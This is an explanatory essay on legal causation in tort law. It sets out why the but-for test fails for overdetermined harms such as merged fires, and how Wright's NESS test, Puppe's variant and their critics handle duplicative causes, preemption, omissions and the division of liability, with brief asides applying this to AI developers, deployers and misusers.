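# The NESS test and the division of legal responsibility among causes that were each enough

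## The but-for test and the two fires that defeat it

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people claim compensation from whoever wrongfully caused them harm. The plaintiff brings the claim against the defendant. Every claim requires a causal link between the defendant's conduct and the plaintiff's harm, which courts in the English-speaking world usually test by asking whether the harm would have happened without that conduct. This test works for most accidents, but it fails when two or more causes were each enough to produce the harm, because the harm would have happened even if any one of them had been absent.

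In 1985, the American law professor Richard Wright named the best-known solution the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was needed to complete some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the harm. After a court identifies the causes, separate rules determine who pays and in what shares. Lawyers developed these ideas in cases about fires, car crashes and polluted streams. An AI catastrophe could have the same structure if one organisation trained the model, another put it into a product and somebody else used it to do damage.

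### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most accident claims are claims in negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. A pedestrian who sues a driver for hitting them must prove all five elements of the claim: the driver owed them a duty of care; the driver breached that duty, say by speeding; the breach was a factual cause of the injury; the injury falls within the scope of liability, meaning the range of consequences for which a careless driver has to answer; and the pedestrian suffered damages, meaning a loss that money has to make good. As Robertson (2009) explains in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the plaintiff normally has to show that factual causation is more likely than not.

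Carelessness alone does not make a defendant liable. As Open Casebook's online textbook chapter *Causation* puts it, there is no tort of "attempted negligence". A driver who speeds through a pedestrian light and hits nobody is not liable for an accident that a careful driver has there a few minutes later.

For a long time, American lawyers failed to separate factual cause from scope of liability. Factual cause concerns what happened, while scope of liability is a legal limit on how far responsibility reaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of a railway that carelessly delays a train, which much later, and much further down the line, meets a flood. Without the delay the train would have avoided the flood, so the delay is a factual cause of the damage. But the risk of a flood is not what makes it careless to run late, and courts generally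 treat such a coincidence as outside the defendant's responsibility. The older name for this limit is proximate cause. "Scope of liability" comes from the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors. Its Restatements set out American case law as rules that courts may adopt or ignore. The first two Restatements of tort law put both inquiries under the heading "legal cause", and Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, blame that choice for 75 years of confusion.

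A finding that somebody was a cause of a loss does not settle how much of it that person must pay. Robertson notes that joint and several liability, the rule that lets a plaintiff collect the whole loss from any one liable defendant, in its standard use governs collection and does not help establish causation. The Institute also separates causation from payment. Anthony Sebok points out in *Damages* that its section on causes that were each enough leaves the division of liability among them to another section.

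### The test on an ordinary accident

The usual test for factual cause is the but-for test. Conduct is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Robertson breaks the inquiry into four steps:

1. Identify the injury.
2. Identify the conduct that was allegedly careless.
3. Imagine the same events with that conduct corrected just enough to make it careful, and with nothing else changed.
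4. Decide whether the injury would probably have happened anyway.

The third step is the most delicate. A speeding motorist's journey should be compared with the same journey at a safe speed. Comparing it with staying at home would make every drive a cause of every collision that happened on it.

*Thompson v. Kaczinski*, decided by the Iowa Supreme Court in 2009, illustrates the steps. Wind had carried a trampoline from a yard onto a rural gravel road, where a motorist came upon it, lost control and crashed. The motorist sued the trampoline's owners. The injury is the harm the motorist suffered in the crash, and the allegedly careless conduct is leaving the trampoline where the wind could take it. If the owners had tied it down and everything else had been the same, the trampoline would have stayed in the yard and the motorist would not have crashed. The owners' failure to tie it down was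 therefore a but-for cause of the injury.

The wind was also a but-for cause, since the untied trampoline would not have moved on a still day. If the motorist had also been driving too fast to stop in time, the excess speed would have been a third. Taking away any one of the three would have prevented the crash. But-for causation does not decide who is liable, however. The Iowa trial judge rejected the claim on the grounds of duty and proximate cause, and the Iowa Supreme Court reversed.

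A harm can have any number of but-for causes, though people often assume it can have only one. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court confirmed this in *Doull v. Foster* (2021), rejecting the plaintiffs' argument that where several possible causes are present, no single one can be "the" but-for cause. Under a Ninth Circuit jury instruction that borrows its wording from the United States Supreme Court, jurors apply the test by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. If one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn, both failures can be but-for causes of the collision.

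*Doull* also shows that the but-for test can rightly clear a negligent defendant when the harm would have happened anyway. A nurse practitioner had negligently failed to diagnose blood clots in a patient's lungs, and the patient later died of complications. A defence expert testified that the disease was by then at least months old and that a correct diagnosis would not have changed the outcome. The jury found negligence but no causation, and the verdict stood.

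Sometimes nobody can say with confidence what would have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a sailor who drowned after going overboard from a tug that carried no life preserver. Even if there had been one on board, it is unclear whether anyone would have thought to throw it, or whether it would have landed near enough. Better evidence would resolve that doubt. The two fires pose a different problem, because everyone knows what would have happened.

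### Two fires, one lodge

The Massachusetts model jury instruction *Motor Vehicle Negligence* (2024) includes a version of the example. Two people camp separately in a very dry forest, and each goes to bed without putting out a campfire. A stiff wind spreads both fires, which join and destroy a hunting lodge. Either fire alone would have destroyed it.

Call the campers A and B. There are four possible combinations of their fires:

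| A's fire | B's fire | The lodge |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads | Spreads | Burns down |
| Put out | Spreads | Burns down |
| Spreads | Put out | Burns down |
| Put out | Put out | Survives |

The top row shows what happened. The owner of the lodge sues A. To apply the but-for test, the court imagines that A had put out the campfire and changes nothing else. In this case, shown in the second row, B's fire still burns down the lodge. A's carelessness was therefore not necessary for the loss, so A is not a cause under this test. The owner then sues B. The court restores A's fire and removes B's, as in the third row, and the lodge still burns down, so B is not a cause either. Both campers escape liability because each can truthfully say that the other's fire would have burned down the lodge anyway.

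The trampoline crash required the trampoline *and* the wind *and* the speed, so removing any one of them would have prevented it, whereas A's fire *or* B's was enough to destroy the lodge. The but-for test removes only one cause at a time, so it never reaches the bottom row, where there is neither fire and the lodge survives.

This result is hard to accept. If A alone had been careless, the owner would have had a good claim for the whole lodge, but a second camper's carelessness defeats that claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, judges have found it absurd to conclude that neither fire was a cause, and they uniformly hold each fire-setter liable where both were at fault.

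Wright and Puppe discuss Friedrich Toepel, who is almost alone in maintaining that neither fire individually was a cause. He suspects that a close enough look at such cases would always show that one of the causes reached the victim first. Wright and Puppe reply that some causes combine before they reach the victim. Fires that merge half a mile from the lodge arrive as one fire, and no amount of detail about the last few seconds will separate them. That seems right, and it means that the puzzle does not come from careless observation.

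One way to patch the but-for test is to let the court remove both fires at once, which reaches the bottom row. The philosopher John Mackie took roughly this view, treating the two fires together as the cause while denying that either was one by itself. That is little use to the owner, who has to sue A or B. Wright and Puppe point out that if the court instead counts every member of the group as a cause, it has no way to keep unrelated fires out of the group. If a third camper, C, had lit a small fire and doused it properly, removing all three fires would still save the lodge, so C would also count as a cause.

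Another idea is to describe the loss in more detail. Perhaps A's fire was not necessary for the lodge to burn down, but it was necessary for the lodge to burn down at that minute, at that heat, and with that pattern of debris. Wright and Puppe object that nobody would choose those details without already believing that both fires had contributed, so the description assumes what the test was supposed to establish. This approach also counts irrelevant things as causes. If the description of an injury includes the victim's hat, the hat becomes one of the injury's causes. In any case, the owner is suing over the loss of the lodge, not the details of how it burned.

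### When one fire gets there first

In a second version of the story, the fires never meet. A's fire reaches the lodge at noon and burns it to the ground. B's fire, which was also big enough to destroy the lodge, reaches the site at one o'clock, when nothing is left to burn.

The but-for test gives the same answers as before. Without A's fire, B's would have destroyed the lodge an hour later, so A escapes liability. Without B's fire, the lodge would still have burned at noon, so B escapes too. But here hardly anyone thinks that both answers are wrong, because A's fire destroyed the lodge and B's did nothing to it.

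Lawyers call the merged fires *duplicative causes* because they operated together, although either would have been enough alone. The noon fire is a case of *preemption*, in which one cause produces the harm before a second process, which would also have produced it, can do so. The term *overdetermination* covers both. A satisfactory test should identify two causes in the first case and only one in the second, whereas the but-for test identifies none in either. Specifying the time of the harm solves the problem for the noon fire, since A's fire was necessary for the destruction at noon. But this does not work for merged fires, or for cases of preemption in which the preempting cause does not make the harm happen earlier.

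The practical importance of this is disputed. The Massachusetts court called cases of several sufficient causes exceedingly rare, but Wright and Puppe say overdetermination is not rare at all. They probably differ partly because Wright and Puppe include preemption, while the court was discussing simultaneous causes.

### A loss that does not come apart

The destruction of the lodge is an *indivisible injury*, a harm that cannot be separated into parts traceable to different causes. Neither camper can point to a half that the other one burned. Death is the plainest example of an indivisible injury. By contrast, if one careless driver breaks a cyclist's arm and, a minute later, another breaks the cyclist's leg, the first driver is responsible for the arm and the second for the leg.

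Indivisibility and overdetermination are separate ideas, though the lodge case involves both. The trampoline crash could leave a motorist with a single indivisible injury even though every one of its causes was necessary. Robertson describes borderline cases in which the injuries are separable in theory, because each wrongdoer caused some of the damage, but the facts give no basis for saying which. Many courts then treat each wrongdoer as a cause of the whole injury. The reason for helping the plaintiff is much the same as with the fires. A student note by Michael Raupp, which the law blog Day on Torts quotes in *The Law of Indivisible Injury*, says the plaintiff would otherwise recover nothing merely for having met two negligent people instead of one.

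In the cyclist's case, once the court knows who caused which harm, it also knows who should pay for it. In the lodge's case, even if a test correctly identified both campers as causes, the court would still have to divide one loss between two responsible people. For any harm of this kind, the court must therefore decide both which contributors count as causes and how to split the loss among them.

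## How the NESS test works

The NESS test treats a cause as a necessary member of a group of conditions that together are enough to produce a result. For example, a campfire can burn down a lodge only if there is also oxygen, dry fuel along the way, wind in the right direction, and no downpour to put the fire out.

### From Mill to Wright

The philosopher John Stuart Mill set out the underlying idea in *A System of Logic* (1843). According to Wright and Puppe, Mill held that under a law of nature, a result follows whenever a whole set of conditions is complete. People call one member of the set "the cause" because it interests them, but Mill saw no scientific ground for ranking it above the others. He also noticed that different sets can lead to the same kind of result, since people die in many ways. But he assumed that only one set would be complete on any one occasion, and the merged fires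 show that this is false.

Lawyers ran into cases with several causes that were each enough more often than philosophers did. In 1931 the German criminal lawyer Karl Engisch argued that courts should trace a connection through the laws of nature from the act to the result, instead of relying on the but-for test alone. He did not spell out the logical form of that connection, but H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré did in their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*. They wrote that a condition may be necessary simply "because it is required to complete this set", meaning a set of conditions that are together sufficient for the harm. Hart and Honoré made this point only as a preliminary to their main project, explaining why people single out some conditions as causes and ignore the rest, and legal scholars paid it little attention.

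Mackie published a similar analysis in 1965, using the acronym INUS for an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. However, he used it to describe causal laws and kept the but-for test for individual events.

Two lawyers later arrived at the same test independently. The German criminal lawyer Ingeborg Puppe (1980), in *Der Erfolg und seine kausale Erklärung im Strafrecht* ("The Result and Its Causal Explanation in Criminal Law"), came to it from the philosophy of science. She often defines a cause as a necessary element of a true causal explanation of the result. Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, revived Hart and Honoré's version, named it NESS, and dropped several of the limits they had placed on it. For example, they had refused to apply it to a person's reasons for acting, or to conduct that merely gives somebody else an opportunity to act.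 Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, report that most scholars regard Wright's analysis as an improvement on Hart and Honoré's.

### The test step by step

The acronym is slightly loose, and Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, tightened the wording after Fumerton and Kress raised technical objections. In substance, the tighter version is this:

*A condition contributed to a harm if, and only if, some set of actual conditions was sufficient for the harm and would not have been sufficient without that condition.*

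In symbols, *c* is a NESS cause of a harm *E* if there is a set *S* of actual conditions such that *S* is sufficient for *E* and *S* without *c* is not. A court could apply this in four steps:

1. List the conditions that actually existed, including background conditions such as the air and the weather.
2. Choose from the list a set that was sufficient for the harm under the relevant causal laws.
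3. Strike the defendant's conduct out of the set, and put nothing in its place.
4. See whether the remaining conditions are still sufficient. If they are not, the conduct is a NESS cause.

If they are still sufficient, the court tries another set. The conduct fails the test only if there is no set that needs it.

Removing a condition from a set is different from imagining the world without it. Under the but-for test, the court imagines that A put out the campfire, then works out what B's fire would have done. Under the NESS test, the court can choose a set that leaves out B's fire. Some critics object that this pretends B's fire did not exist. Wright and Puppe reply that leaving a condition out of a description does not deny that it existed. But the court must check that nothing it left out stopped the set from being complete. If a cloudburst had put out A's fire on the way, for example,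 the court could not ignore it, because any sufficient set containing A's fire must also include the absence of heavy rain.

For a set of conditions to be sufficient, a causal law must connect conditions of that kind with harms of that kind, and every condition in the "if" part of the law must have been present on the occasion. Nobody could write out the full law for the burning of lodges, so courts use rough generalisations, such as that a large fire in dry weather will burn down a wooden building in its path. They usually take the generalisation for granted in cases about fires and collisions, but in cases about toxic substances it is often the main issue in dispute.

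### Why the set must have nothing to spare

The NESS test requires a cause to be a necessary member of a sufficient set. Puppe shows that membership alone would be far too weak a requirement. Suppose that conditions *q*, *r* and *s* are together sufficient for the harm. Then *q*, *r*, *s* and *v* are also sufficient, whatever *v* is, because adding a fact to conditions that already guarantee a result does not remove the guarantee. If membership were enough, every fact would therefore be a cause of every harm.

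Wright's example is a pink ribbon in the hair of the person who carelessly started the fire. The fire, the oxygen, the dry fuel and the ribbon make up a sufficient set. But the other conditions are still sufficient without the ribbon, so the ribbon was not necessary for the set to be sufficient. The same is true of every sufficient set that includes the ribbon, because ribbons are not part of any causal law about fires.

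A sufficient set with no unnecessary members is *minimally sufficient*, meaning that if any member is removed, the rest are no longer enough. One harm can have several minimally sufficient sets of different sizes, so a minimally sufficient set need not be the smallest one available. The court can remove unnecessary members before or after testing the fire, because a set that needs the fire to be sufficient will still need it once the ribbon is removed. A NESS cause is therefore a member of at least one minimally sufficient set of actual conditions.

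### Fires, votes and polluted water

For the merged campfires, one minimally sufficient set consists of A's fire, the oxygen, the dry forest, the wind, the absence of heavy rain and a lodge still standing when the fire arrives. If the court strikes out A's fire, nothing in the set would burn the lodge, so A's fire is a cause. A second set has B's fire in place of A's and is otherwise much the same, so B's fire is also a cause. The owner can now sue either camper, and neither can escape by pointing to the other. (A fire that arrives an hour after the lodge has burned down does not qualify, since its set lacks a standing lodge.)

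Each of those fires was enough to cause the damage without the other, but in a vote, no single person's vote may be enough. Suppose the three directors of a company, P, Q and R, all vote to keep selling a dangerous product, and the motion needs two votes to pass. If P had voted against, the motion would still have passed with Q's and R's votes, so P's vote was not a but-for cause. Nor was it enough to pass the motion alone. Q and R can make the same argument, and if the law accepted it, a unanimous board would be safer from liability than a divided one.

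Suppose P, Q and R all vote for a motion that needs two votes to pass. Under the NESS test, the court can choose the set that contains P's and Q's votes but not R's. That set is enough to carry the motion, but it would not be without P's vote, so P's vote is a cause. The same set shows that Q's vote is a cause, and pairing R's vote with either of the others shows that R's is too. The German Federal Court of Justice decided a case of this kind in 1990.

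The NESS test can apply to voting even though it is based on laws of nature and a company's rules are not natural laws. Wright and Puppe accept that a rule about majorities has no physical effect by itself. It takes effect only when people recognise that the motion has passed and act on it, so the causal chain runs from the votes through the people who count them and carry out the decision.

The same arithmetic works for pollution. Suppose three mills each release an amount X of waste into a stream, and 2X is enough to make the water unusable. No single mill's waste is necessary or sufficient for that result, but any two mills' waste forms a sufficient set in which both contributions are necessary. Unlike votes, the waste mixes together, but this does not affect the test, which requires only that the conditions in the set were actually present.

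Real cases can involve many more contributors. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, which a New York court decided in 1904, 26 mill owners discharged sewage and other waste into a creek. The court described each owner's share as "merely nominal", but the combined stench had made the plaintiff's land downstream useless. "No one defendant caused that injury," the court said. "All of the defendants did cause it." Wright uses the NESS test to show that this seemingly paradoxical conclusion is sound. Suppose that the discharges were equal and that 15 of them were enough to do the damage. For any one mill, the court can form a set from its discharge and 14 others. Without that mill's discharge, the other 14 are not enough. The test requires only one such set, though there are more than four million ways to choose the 14 others.

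In cases like these, the NESS test, unlike any combination of the older tests, identifies causes that were neither necessary for the harm nor sufficient for it without other causes of the same type.

### The small mill beside the large one

Now suppose there are only two mills. The large mill releases 2N units of waste and the small mill releases N. It takes 2N units to ruin the stream. The large mill is plainly a cause, because its waste was enough by itself, and without it the stream would have contained only N units.

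The small mill is a harder case. The stream would have been ruined without its waste, and its N units were not enough to ruin the stream alone. Putting the two discharges into one set does not help, because if the court removes the small mill's waste, the large mill's 2N units are still sufficient. The small mill therefore looks like the pink ribbon, even though its waste was in the water and the ribbon had nothing to do with the fire.

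Wright and Puppe disagree about this case. Wright thinks the small mill is a cause, and argues for this by describing the large mill's waste differently. The large mill released 2N units, so it also released *at least N*. The court can form a set from this fact and the fact that the small mill released N. Together they guarantee a total of at least 2N. Without the small mill, the set guarantees only N, which is not enough, so the small mill is necessary to the set under this description.

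Wright argues that this is not a trick with words, because "at least N" truly describes what the large mill did. His main argument is a comparison with the three equal mills. If the 2N units had come from two mills releasing N each, the small mill would have been one of three equal contributors, and both Wright and Puppe would count it as a cause. The water contains the same waste in both cases, and who supplied which part of it cannot matter to a question about what physically happened.

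Puppe also uses the words "at least", but she puts them in the causal law, which here would be that a stream becomes unusable if it receives at least 2N units of waste. A single discharge of 2N or more meets that condition, and so do smaller discharges that reach 2N only in combination, which is why she agrees about the three equal mills. But when one discharge meets the condition by itself, she does not count another that was too small to do so. In her view, the court has to apply the test to the conditions as they actually were. The large mill released 2N units, and that fully explains the ruined stream. The small mill counts as a cause only because Wright describes the large mill's discharge as smaller than it was.

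Puppe's position keeps the test close to her idea of a cause as a necessary part of the explanation. Its weakness is that the small mill's status as a cause depends on how its neighbours are organised. If two of three equal mills joined their pipes and released their waste together, the third would apparently stop being a cause, although the stream received the same waste. That is hard to defend for substances that mix, and I cannot see what fact about the water itself Puppe could use to justify it.

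Wright's position also has a drawback, because it sets no lower limit on the size of a contribution. If the small mill had released a single bucketful, a court could describe the large mill's waste as "at least 2N minus one bucketful", and the bucketful would then be necessary for the set to be sufficient. Wright and Puppe note that the law generally denies liability for contributions that are trivial beside another's, but under a separate rule about responsibility. For substances that mix, Wright's answer still seems better, since it does not depend on who owns which pipe.

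### Contributing to a condition that was more than met

This arithmetic assumes that the court knows the quantities, which it often does not. In *Corey v. Havener*, a Massachusetts case from 1902, two noisy motorcycles passed a horse-drawn wagon at high speed, one on each side. The horse bolted, injuring the wagon's driver. Either motorcycle alone might have frightened the horse, or it might have taken both. The court did not require the driver to prove which was true, only that each motorcycle had contributed. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, a Minnesota case from 1920 about merged fires, the plaintiff likewise did not have to prove that the railway's fire alone could have done the damage.

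Wright concedes that jurors cannot be expected to work with "at least" descriptions, and he came to prefer a simpler version. It uses the removal step only to write the causal law, which must list the kinds of conditions that are sufficient and nothing superfluous. The court then looks at what actually happened and treats as a cause anything that helped to meet one of the listed conditions, even if that condition was met several times over.

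In the horse case, the causal law requires a noise loud enough to frighten the horse. Both motorcycles were making that noise, so both were causes, and nobody has to measure how loud each one was. In the stream case, the causal law requires 2N units of waste. The water contained 3N, some of it from the small mill, so the mill was a cause too. A contribution must also fit with the other conditions in the causal law, so a fire that arrives after the lodge has been destroyed is not a cause.

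Wright drafted a rule for the Restatement along these lines. Conduct would count as a cause if it was necessary for the injury, was sufficient independently of any competing condition, or was a relevant part, "no matter how minimal", of a completed causal story. Juries would hear only the but-for test unless the case involved duplicative or competing causes.

The simpler version also works for human decisions. If someone considered a piece of information and it counted in favour of what they did, it was a cause of the decision, even if their other reasons would have been enough. Wright and Puppe agree on this result but not on the theory behind it. Wright thinks mental processes follow causal laws, though very complicated ones. Puppe does not, and so defines causing a decision as giving a person a reason they accept.

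Puppe objects that Wright's simpler version no longer applies the test directly to the individual case. She would rather keep the removal step there, put "at least" into the causal law, and accept some imprecision when several people contribute to one quantity. Wright answers that her method doesn't help in *Anderson* or *Corey*, where nobody knows the quantities. His version suits the evidence courts usually have, but the court must understand the physical process well enough to tell a real contribution from something merely present. That is easy for noise, water and fire, but it could be much harder for a process that nobody understands well.

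### Two older tests as special cases

Before the NESS test, many courts counted conduct as a cause if it was either a but-for cause or *independently sufficient*. Conduct is independently sufficient if it would have been enough without the competing causes, such as the other fire. It can still depend on background conditions, since even the largest fire needs oxygen. The following table applies these tests to the cases above.

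| Conduct | But-for cause? | Independently sufficient? | NESS cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of the merged fires | No | Yes | Yes |
| Any of three votes, where two suffice | No | No | Yes |
| Any of three equal discharges, where two suffice | No | No | Yes |
| The large mill's 2N, where 2N suffices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The small mill's N, where 2N suffices | No | No | Wright: yes; Puppe: no |

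Both older tests pick out particular kinds of NESS cause. A but-for cause belongs to every minimally sufficient set, including any that a rival process would have completed if the actual one had not. An independently sufficient cause belongs to a minimally sufficient set that contains none of its competitors. A NESS cause only has to belong to one minimally sufficient set that was actually complete. In the lodge case, the dry weather belongs to both the set with A's fire and the set with B's, so it is a but-for cause of the loss even though neither fire is.

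Conduct that passes the but-for test is a cause, but conduct that fails it may still be a cause. Wright therefore recommends starting with the but-for test and applying the NESS test only if the conduct fails and still seems to have contributed. In an ordinary crash with a single sufficient set, both tests give the same answer, so the simpler but-for test is enough.

Competing causes can be of different kinds, as when one weakens an object and another overloads it. In another of Wright's examples, a chain can hold 200 pounds. Bob carelessly lets one link rust, so the chain can now hold only 150. Carol, who knows the limit but not about the rust, hangs 220 pounds on it, and it breaks at the rusty link. If the link had been sound, 220 pounds would still have broken the chain. If Carol had kept to 200 pounds, the rusty link would still have given way, so neither person's carelessness was a but-for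 cause. But the rust was sufficient together with a load of at least 200 pounds, and Carol's overload was sufficient together with a chain that could hold no more than 200, so both were NESS causes.

### Why the but-for test cannot be patched

Defenders of the but-for test have tried to repair it rather than replace it. One repair is to describe the harm in finer detail, which was long the prevailing approach in German criminal law. Puppe collected examples of its results. In one, a railway worker switches a train from one track to another when a landslide has blocked both. The passengers would have died anyway, but the worker determined exactly where they died, so on a detailed description the worker caused their deaths. In another, somebody calls out to a man who is about to be struck. He turns his head, and the fatal blow lands on the side of his skull instead of the back. The caller caused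 his death if the description includes the position of the wound, but not if it mentions only a fatal head wound.

Supporters of this approach try to exclude irrelevant details, but they have no principled way to do it. If an artist paints a vase and somebody else smashes it, supporters deny that the artist caused the damage, because the paint is not part of the damage. But "a painted vase broke" is just as true as "a vase broke", and the facts don't determine which description is correct.

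Wright and Puppe trace the problem to the assumption that whole events cause other whole events. A complete description of any event would have to include the state of the entire universe. The legal question is whether one feature of the defendant's conduct, such as leaving a fire burning, caused one kind of injury, such as the loss of a building. Even specifying the exact time of the injury does not always help. In Engisch's example, a murder victim's father pushes the executioner aside and releases the trapdoor at the exact moment the executioner would have done it. The father plainly caused the death, but he did not change its time or manner.

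Treating the causes as a group also fails. Under the German "formula of alternatives", several conditions are all causes if the harm would have happened without any single one of them but not without all of them. Wright and Puppe point out that this contradicts the but-for test, because a condition can qualify only if it was *not* necessary. Without that restriction, any fact could count as a cause if it were paired with a real one. Even with it, the formula counts C's properly doused campfire as a cause. The NESS test excludes the campfire because each condition in a set must be necessary for that set to be sufficient, and a fire that never spread is not necessary to any set.

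Other writers would let a court ignore backup causes when it imagines what would have happened. Puppe tests this with an example of two boys playing football in front of a wall. One kicks the ball at the wall, and the other heads it away and through a shop window. Without the header, the ball would have bounced off the wall and broken the same window. To count the header as a cause, the court has to ignore the bounce, but then it cannot say where the ball would have gone, because the laws of motion send the ball into the wall and back.

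The tort scholar Jane Stapleton's "targeted but-for" test is the repair closest to the NESS test, and Wright at first hoped it might be a practical way of applying his own. The court removes other factors one by one until it reaches a situation in which the harm might still have happened, but not without the defendant's conduct. This works for the merged fires, because A's fire becomes necessary once B's is removed. The test does not count the small mill as a cause, because only removing the large mill's waste saves the stream. Its more serious fault appears when B's fire arrives an hour late. If A's fire is removed, B's would have destroyed the lodge, and if B's is removed as well, the lodge survives. The test therefore counts the late fire as a cause of the loss, although the lodge had already burned down when it arrived.

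## Preemption, omissions and the charge of circularity

Under the NESS test, a fire that arrives an hour late does not count as a cause, because nothing is left for it to burn. Scholars disagree much more about two other kinds of case. In one, a deadly process is already under way inside the victim when something else kills them. In the other, two people each fail to act, and the harm would have been prevented only if both had acted.

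### The poison and the axe

Suppose a victim drinks tea containing a poison that has no antidote and kills in an hour. Ten minutes later, an attacker who doesn't know about the poison beheads the victim with an axe. Hardly anyone doubts that the axe caused the death and the poison did not. Under the but-for test, however, neither is a cause, because each would have killed the victim within the hour without the other.

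The axe passes the NESS test easily, but it is hard to stop the poison from passing too. The victim drank a deadly dose, had no immunity to it and could get no antidote. Together with the laws of biology, those facts entail that the victim will be dead by the end of the hour, and without the poison they do not. If "sufficient" means only this, the poison is a necessary member of a sufficient set, and so a cause. Checking whether the court left out a fact that made the set insufficient, such as a cloudburst that would have saved the lodge from the fire, does not help either. The axe is no such fact, because it did not save the victim from dying.

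Wright excludes the poison because he requires every condition of the causal law to have actually existed, so a guarantee of death is not enough. The law for death by this poison requires the poison to stay in a living body for an hour, and here it had only ten minutes. The law for death by beheading requires a living victim and a severed neck, and both existed. If the axe had fallen just as the hour ended, the conditions of both laws would have been met, and Wright would count both the axe and the poison as causes.

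The same reasoning applies to a puzzle about a desert traveller. One enemy poisons the traveller's water keg. A second enemy, who does not know about the poison, empties the keg, and the traveller dies of thirst. Wright counts only the second enemy's act as a cause, because nobody drank the poison. Stapleton objects that this assumes the traveller would not have noticed the poison. If it smelled too strong for the traveller to drink the water, the first enemy had already taken away the only drinkable supply. Wright replies that to die that way, the traveller would have had to smell the water and refuse it, and the keg was empty before that could happen. A process that never finished is not a cause, and it does not stop the process that did finish from being one. This would also matter if a developer argued that a misuser would otherwise have turned to another AI model.

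### Whether the requirement assumes the answer

Fumerton and Kress argue that Wright can exclude such cases only by relying on the idea of causation that the test was supposed to explain. They distinguish two meanings of "sufficient". Conditions are *lawfully sufficient* for a result if they and the laws of nature together entail it. They are *causally sufficient* if they also bring it about. Anyone who knows the angle of the sun and the length of a flagpole's shadow can work out the pole's height, but the shadow does not cause that height. Similarly, a falling barometer can be a reliable sign of a storm without causing it.

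Fumerton and Kress press the point with an example that Wright had used. A collapsed bridge blocks a river and keeps a ship from reaching port. A second bridge, further upriver, has also collapsed and would have stopped the ship anyway. Wright said that the second collapse did not cause the delay because the ship never reached it. Fumerton and Kress reply that the second collapse, the ship's position below it and the lack of another route together entail that the ship will not reach port, whether or not it gets as far as the second bridge. The second collapse therefore passes the test if lawful sufficiency is enough. If Wright insists on causal sufficiency instead, they say, the test comes close to "defining causation as causation".

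Wright accepted that the earlier account had not been explicit enough, and said that it had always meant causal sufficiency. In a causal law, the conditions in the "if" part lead to the result in the "then" part, and not the reverse. This direction resolves the shadow and barometer examples. But in a later definition, which Beckers (2020) quotes in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, Wright explains the direction by saying that the conditions cause the result. The definition therefore won't satisfy a philosopher who wants to define causation without already using the concept.

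The objection is less serious for a court, because a court usually asks a narrower question. A toxicologist can learn from other cases that the poison takes an hour to kill a living person. A pathologist can find that this victim lived for only ten minutes after drinking it. Neither has to decide beforehand what killed the victim, but together their findings rule out the poison. A court can therefore use the test to apply general causal knowledge to one event. Fumerton and Kress allow that a version built on causal sufficiency could still be valuable for this purpose.

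The bridge example is harder for Wright. To exclude the second bridge, the court needs a law under which a collapsed bridge delays only ships that reach it. Other true generalisations about blocked rivers omit this condition, so the court has to recognise which one describes how bridges delay ships. Nobody will disagree about that, but when the workings of a toxic substance are unknown, experts may disagree about which generalisation describes them, and the NESS test cannot settle the dispute.

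Fumerton and Kress also object that the test assumes earlier conditions guarantee later ones. Suppose somebody plants a bomb in a house that will go off when a radioactive element with a half-life of a thousand years decays. By bad luck, the element decays after five minutes. Nothing guaranteed that it would, so they conclude that planting the bomb was not part of any sufficient set. The but-for test gives the right answer here, but it also fails if a neighbour has planted an ordinary bomb that would have gone off ten minutes later.

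Wright could give a fairly good reply. The decay was an actual condition, so the court can include it in the set. The planted bomb and the decay were together enough to destroy the house, and the decay would have done no damage without the bomb. The test requires a sufficient set for the destruction, but not for the decay. This reply fails if the careless conduct only raised the chance of an event that nothing guaranteed, because no set containing the conduct would then be sufficient for the event, however much the conduct had increased the risk.

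### The brakes that nobody pressed

In *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams*, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in 1928, a company had rented out a car with defective brakes. The driver carelessly failed to apply them, and the car hit a pedestrian. Repairing the brakes would not have prevented the accident, because the driver did not press them, and neither would pressing them, because they did not work. Under the but-for test, neither failure was a cause. The court held that the rental company was not liable, because its negligence had not caused the accident.

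In 1985, Wright reached the same result with the NESS test. Defective brakes have an effect only if somebody tries to use them. The driver did not try, so the driver's failure caused the accident and preempted any effect of the company's failure. (If the driver had left the brakes alone because they were known to be useless, the company's failure would have been a but-for cause.)

Fischer (1992), in *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases*, showed that the argument works just as well in reverse. A failure to press the brakes has an effect only if the brakes work. These brakes did not work, so the company's failure to repair them caused the accident and preempted any effect of the driver's failure to press them. Fischer traces the problem to the freedom to choose what goes into the set of conditions. A fire can simply be left out, but leaving out the failure to repair means imagining that the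 car had good brakes, and leaving out the driver's failure means imagining that the driver pressed them.

Hart and Honoré discussed a fire that breaks out because two people each fail to turn off a switch, when both switches had to be off to prevent it. They counted both failures as causes. Yet when an employer failed to provide safety equipment that a worker would not have used, they denied that the employer's failure was a cause. Fischer found these answers hard to reconcile, because in both cases two people had to act to prevent the harm and neither did. Fischer concluded that the but-for test offers no solution, while the NESS test "provides too many". Courts therefore have to decide such cases on policy grounds, or by some intuition about causation that the tests leave out.

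According to Wright, Stapleton adopted Fischer's conclusion and extended it to overdetermination in general. On that view, once everyone agrees about the brakes and the pedal, an argument about which failure was a cause is an argument about who should be responsible. Stapleton later accepted that a factual question must be answered first, but still thought responsibility was the characteristic problem in these cases.

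Wright admitted in 2001 that the original explanation was too brief and looked reversible, and added the concept of *causal priority*. Braking starts when the driver presses the pedal, and the condition of the brakes matters only after that. If the driver never presses it, the process stops at the first step. Priority depends on the order of steps in the mechanism, not on who was careless first, which here was the company. The two switches have no such order because each can work without the other, so both failures are causes of the fire.

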